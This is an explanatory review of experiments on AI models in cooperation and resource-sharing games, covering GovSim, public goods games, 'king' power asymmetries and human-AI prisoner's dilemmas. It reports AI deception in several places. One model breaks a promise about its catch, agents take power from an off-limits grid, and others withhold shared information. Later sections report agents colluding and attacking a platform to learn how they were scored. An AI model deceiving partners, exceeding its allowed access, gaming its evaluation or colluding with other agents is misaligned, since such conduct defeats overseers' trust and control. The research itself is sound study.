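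If each player pays 20, the group is safe and everyone keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 unless the disaster happens, which leaves an average of 36 when the risk is 10 percent and 4 when it is 90 percent. Paying is better for the group only when the risk is above 50 percent.

Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen paid close to 20 whether the risk was high or low, and Grok usually paid far more. All except GPT also paid when there was no risk and paying helped nobody. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules responded much more to the risk. They reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 percent and in none when it was 10 percent.

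Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when asked separately which strategy would earn more, but this hardly affected how they played. A strong dislike of risk could explain why they paid when the risk was low, but not why Claude and Gemini paid when it was zero.

When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, Claude's average payment at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's fell from 20 to 1.4. Grok still paid 37. Generous play in these games may therefore be a default that a single sentence of instruction can remove.

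Groups that paid exactly enough could also fail easily when one member was replaced. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target when the risk was above zero, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid its share for nine rounds and then paid nothing in the tenth.

Huynh and colleagues then simulated what would happen if agents copied whichever model earned more. Within a group, agents that contribute less earn more, so in a population of six, copying favored Qwen. When the risk was 90 percent, these groups reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent when the researchers picked models at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, copying favored the dependable Gemini at moderate and high risk. Whether less generous AIs crowd out generous ones therefore depends partly on how many others they mix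 with.

### How scarcity changes the results

Several later experiments build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. Together the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if they leave less than 5 tons, the fish die out. In other versions they share a pasture, or a river that their factories pollute.

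Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and the more capable ones were better at preserving a shared resource. Small models usually exhausted it in the first month. GPT-4o, the most successful, preserved it for the full 12 months in 53 percent of runs. Models that were better at working out what other agents believed also tended to make the resource last longer. These results support the view that intelligence helps agents share resources, at least among the models of 2024.

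In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents pass binding laws for their lake. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, 35 in total. The lake can supply 50 units a round indefinitely in the plentiful version but only 28 in the scarce version, where somebody has to starve or leave unless the group has saved enough. Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models.

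| Version | Runs in which the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved |
|---|---|
| Plentiful, no laws | 52.5% |
| Plentiful, with laws | 75% |
| Scarce, no laws | 0% |
| Scarce, with laws | 2.5% |
| Scarce, with laws and more reasoning | 27.5% |
| Scarce, with laws and a starting reserve of 100 units | 27.5% |

The benefit of laws in the plentiful version could be due to chance, given how many comparisons Rehm made. More reasoning and the reserve had clearer effects, and both raised the success rate by the same amount. With the reserve, all five agents stayed in the group in ten of the eleven successful runs. With more reasoning, the group survived by expelling at least one member in all eleven successful runs.

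Agents were reluctant to expel anyone they could identify. In Rehm's experiment, the same removal law passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55 percent when the removal would come in a later crisis. Agents also favored themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, voted for its own proposals 85 percent of the time when they would remove another agent and 3 percent when they would remove Qwen.

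*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) also found that the effect of ability depends on scarcity. Seven very small models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that had room for only some of them, like cars sharing a few charging points. The most sophisticated populations combined different models and learned from experience. They almost never overloaded the resource when it had room for well over half the models, but when it had room for fewer than half, they overloaded it more often than simple agents that decided at random whether to use it.

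The comparison favors the simple agents, because Johnson set them to try to use the resource at a rate that would just fill it on average. But Johnson also cites an experiment with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which larger models did worse at the same game. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) likewise finds that language models coordinate no better than people or simple rules when capacity is limited.

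### Whether reasoning makes models more selfish

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used one-round games to compare reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, with models that answer directly. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute their points to a project that doubles the total and divides it equally. A player gets back only half a point for each point contributed, so keeping the points is the selfish choice, but everyone doubles their points if they all contribute. The table shows how often models cooperated in 100 trials of each game.

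| Direct model and reasoning model | Public goods, direct | Public goods, reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, direct | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every pair of models, but only slightly in Claude, and DeepSeek's model was already selfish without reasoning. Differences between developers' models were therefore as large as the effect of reasoning. The reasoning model o1 also gave up points to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly less often than GPT-4o did (59 percent against 98 percent), though the effect of reasoning on punishment varied among the other models.

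Li and Shirado then had groups of four play the public goods game ten times. Groups of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, while groups of o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

This resembles how intelligent people play when there is only one round. The researchers deliberately told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that they would play again. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether reasoning models would cooperate if they knew that cooperation would benefit them later. In preliminary trials, o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more resources, which fits the view that abundance reduces rivalry.

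Models can fail to help one another even when helping takes nothing away from them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information that they needed to complete tasks, and told them to maximize the group's total revenue. Information is nonrival, so an agent that shared a piece still had it. Across eight models, general ability didn't predict success. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, Claude Sonnet 4 65 percent, o3-mini 50 percent and the more capable o3 only 17 percent.

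o3 fell short mostly because it withheld information. It completed 95 percent of the possible tasks when software answered every request for information automatically, but 15 percent when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had been withholding information. AIs may therefore still need rewards for sharing, even in an economy full of nonrival goods.

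### What happens when one agent has more power

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of a model a pool of $120 to share for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled each round, up to $120, and the agents earned points both from what they took and from what remained. When all four agents had equal power, GPT-5 and o3 preserved the pool in all five runs. So reasoning models can cooperate when they all benefit from making a shared resource last.

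Borah then made one agent a "king" that moves last, sees how much the others have taken, and can take everything left. With a GPT-5 king, the pool never lasted 12 rounds. When the king still moved last but could take no more per round than the others, GPT-5 again preserved the pool every time. The same limit was not enough for several other models.

The GPT-5 kings didn't even serve their own interests. All four agents together earned an average of 185 points in those games, while each agent averaged 231 when they were equals. Thompson argues that a patient, selfish ruler would leave people enough to keep producing, but GPT-5 ruined a resource it could have kept using.

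The older GPT-4o preserved the pool in all five runs as king, and o3 did so in two. In the successful runs that Borah describes in detail, the king took little until the last round, then took a large share. This is what one would expect from a selfish ruler who plans ahead, since no later round depended on the pool.

### People playing against AI

In the AI experiments discussed so far, AI agents played only with other AI agents. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) recruited 234 people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

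People cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds when they could not chat with it, and in 84 percent when they could chat once before each game. Letting them chat before every round raised cooperation by less than one further percentage point. People who could chat before every round cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person.

When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always betrayed the AI first. GPT-5.2 started by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten, but once betrayed, it retaliated for longer than people did. An AI like this would rarely start a conflict, but a human mistake could lead to a long one. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

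### Why talk and training can push either way

Communication also reduced overuse of the resource in GovSim by 21 percent. Agents did better still when Piatti and colleagues asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. By contrast, in a simulation in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash did not try to talk or cooperate. They quickly drained a shared battery and then took power from a grid that was off limits.

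Talk helps less if agents don't mean what they say. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash broke promises to other agents. In one fishing game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing and then caught five fish, reasoning that the others had caught none and the lake had fish to spare. That lie didn't harm the lake, but agents that expect such lies have less reason to limit their own catch.

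How developers train a model may matter more than how intelligent it is. Huynh and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to contribute their share unless told otherwise, though they didn't test this. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) studied simpler programs that learned from their own rewards. Without outside incentives, they usually learned to betray each other. When another program added rewards and punishments, they learned to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after these incentives ended, but in others cooperation collapsed.

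### How far the results carry over

These games are small, and most of the AI results come from few runs per condition. Borah ran each game five times per model, and Huynh and colleagues ran ten games per condition. Most of the newest models tested were cheaper versions that companies might run in large numbers, so the results may not apply to the most capable systems.

The models' goals came from researchers' instructions or from habits acquired in training. An AI that acted selfishly because it was instructed to hasn't shown that it wants resources for itself, and one that played generously might not do so if it had its own goals. In one of Rehm's tests, changing one sentence raised agents' willingness to remove themselves from 2.5 to 91 percent.

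Models may also recognize a famous game or suspect a test. Li and Shirado hid that their game would repeat, partly because models may have read that cooperation is the best strategy in a repeated game. Researchers can check for this by changing how real the situation seems. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents can share energy or kill one another for it, and some versions add a line saying they are players in a simulation game.

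Outside such games, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated with one another in July 2026, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research that Greenblatt (2026) summarizes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that their apparent motive was to learn how they were being scored, not to gain resources.

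Shortly before that attack, METR wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. It knew of no agents that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

The experiments also leave out much of what makes a powerful AI dangerous. In Anwar and Georgalos's games, the person and the AI had equal power, and neither could disable the other. The AI couldn't copy itself, gain power between rounds or find a way to do without its human partner.
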